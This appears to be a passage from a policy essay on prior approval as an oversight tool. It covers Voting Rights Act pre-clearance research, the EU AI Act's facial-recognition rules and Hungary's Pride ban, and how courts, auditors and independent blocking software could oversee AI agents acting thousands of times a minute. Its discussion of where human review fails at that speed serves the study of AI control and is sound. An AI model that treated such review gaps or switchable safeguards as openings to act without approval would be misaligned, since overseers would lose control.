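- Ang (2019), in *Do 40-Year-Old Facts Still Matter?*, studied places that came under the Act in 1975 and estimated that pre-clearance raised turnout there by 4 to 8 percentage points in the long run.
- Raze (2022), in *Voting Rights and the Resilience of Black Turnout*, found that ending pre-clearance did not significantly reduce the turnout of Black voters relative to white voters.
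- Morris and Grange (2024), in *Growing Racial Disparities in Voter Turnout, 2008–2022*, found that the racial gap in turnout grew almost twice as fast in places the Act had covered as in similar places elsewhere.

The last two findings may both be right, because Morris and Grange followed voters through later elections. Turnout is also an incomplete measure, because campaigns may work harder to bring out voters who feel threatened, and a person who waits four hours to vote still counts as having voted. The North Carolina case is stronger evidence that pre-clearance mattered, because the lawmakers acted as soon as they no longer needed approval and the courts took almost three years to stop them.

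Officials could also ignore the Act. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, South Dakota made more than 600 changes between 1976 and 2002 that affected voting in two mostly Native American counties, and submitted fewer than ten for approval. Voters could have had the others blocked by suing, but they first had to find out about them.

### Europe's rule on live facial recognition

The EU's rule on live biometric identification has applied only since February 2025, and there is no known count of requests or refusals. Police cannot use the rule's exceptions until their country passes a law allowing them, which it must send to the European Commission within 30 days. Sweden's government proposed such a law in 2025. Better evidence should come, because national authorities must report on the use of these systems every year and the Commission must publish combined figures.

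Hungary has shown how a government might avoid the need for prior approval. In March 2025 its parliament banned Pride marches and allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Joining a banned march is a minor offence, for which the AI Act does not allow live identification. Article 5(3) requires approval only for live identification, and it was disputed whether the Hungarian system counted as live, since police could take pictures first and send them for matching later. Civil-liberties groups said it did, because the Act also covers systems that work after a short delay.

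### From thousands a year to thousands a minute

At 1,000 requests a minute, the surveillance court would receive all its 2025 wiretap and search applications in about 15 seconds, and the Justice Department would receive a year's voting changes in 20 minutes. By the FBI's own figures, its seven auditors each had to check about 20 searches a week in 2025. At the volume of early 2021, each would have had to check more than 17,000 a week, or one every eight seconds, which would make careful review impossible.

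A court could cope with that volume only by approving a programme's rules and leaving software to apply them. An opposing lawyer could still be very useful at that stage by challenging the rules themselves, as the outside lawyers did in 2018, and by choosing difficult test cases to run through the system. But she could not speak for each person, so people whose circumstances nobody had anticipated would have no one to argue for them. An AI advocate could write an objection in every case, but no judge would have time to read all the objections.

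Software could make requests to the court more accurate. It could compare each statement in a request with the record it cites and reject any that did not match, which would catch most of the errors Horowitz's staff found in the Woods files. Omissions would be harder to catch, because a program would have to search the agency's other records for facts that helped the target, such as Page's history with the CIA. An AI model might do this more thoroughly than a busy agent, provided it had access to those records and the agency had not told it what to ignore.

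An emergency exception would need to limit the number of actions, because AI agents could take about 10 million actions in seven days at a rate of 1,000 a minute.

Later checks work better, because the accuracy of a random sample depends mostly on its own size. If 2 percent of a system's decisions are wrong, an audit of 3,000 will usually put the error rate between 1.5 and 2.5 percent, even if the system has made 70 million decisions. That is enough for a judge to decide whether to suspend the programme, but it does little for the people already affected. At 1,000 decisions a minute, the system would make 28,800 mistakes a day, and the audit would find about 60 of them. The sample also has to come from a complete record, which the FBI did not have while its filter was not being logged.

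Mistakes by AI agents would probably come in clusters too, because copies of one model would all share any misunderstanding of the rules. Between December 2023 and May 2024, 5.29 percent of the FBI searches that the government reviewed broke the rules. Without the searches of one analyst who had misunderstood the rules, the figure would have been 1.61 percent.

The penalty for acting without approval might work better with AI than it has with people. When the FBI skipped the court orders that Congress required in 2018, somebody had to discover it afterwards. The separate program in the benefits example could block unapproved commands as fast as the agents sent them. But the agency must not control that program, or officials could switch it off as easily as South Dakota's officials failed to submit their voting changes for approval.
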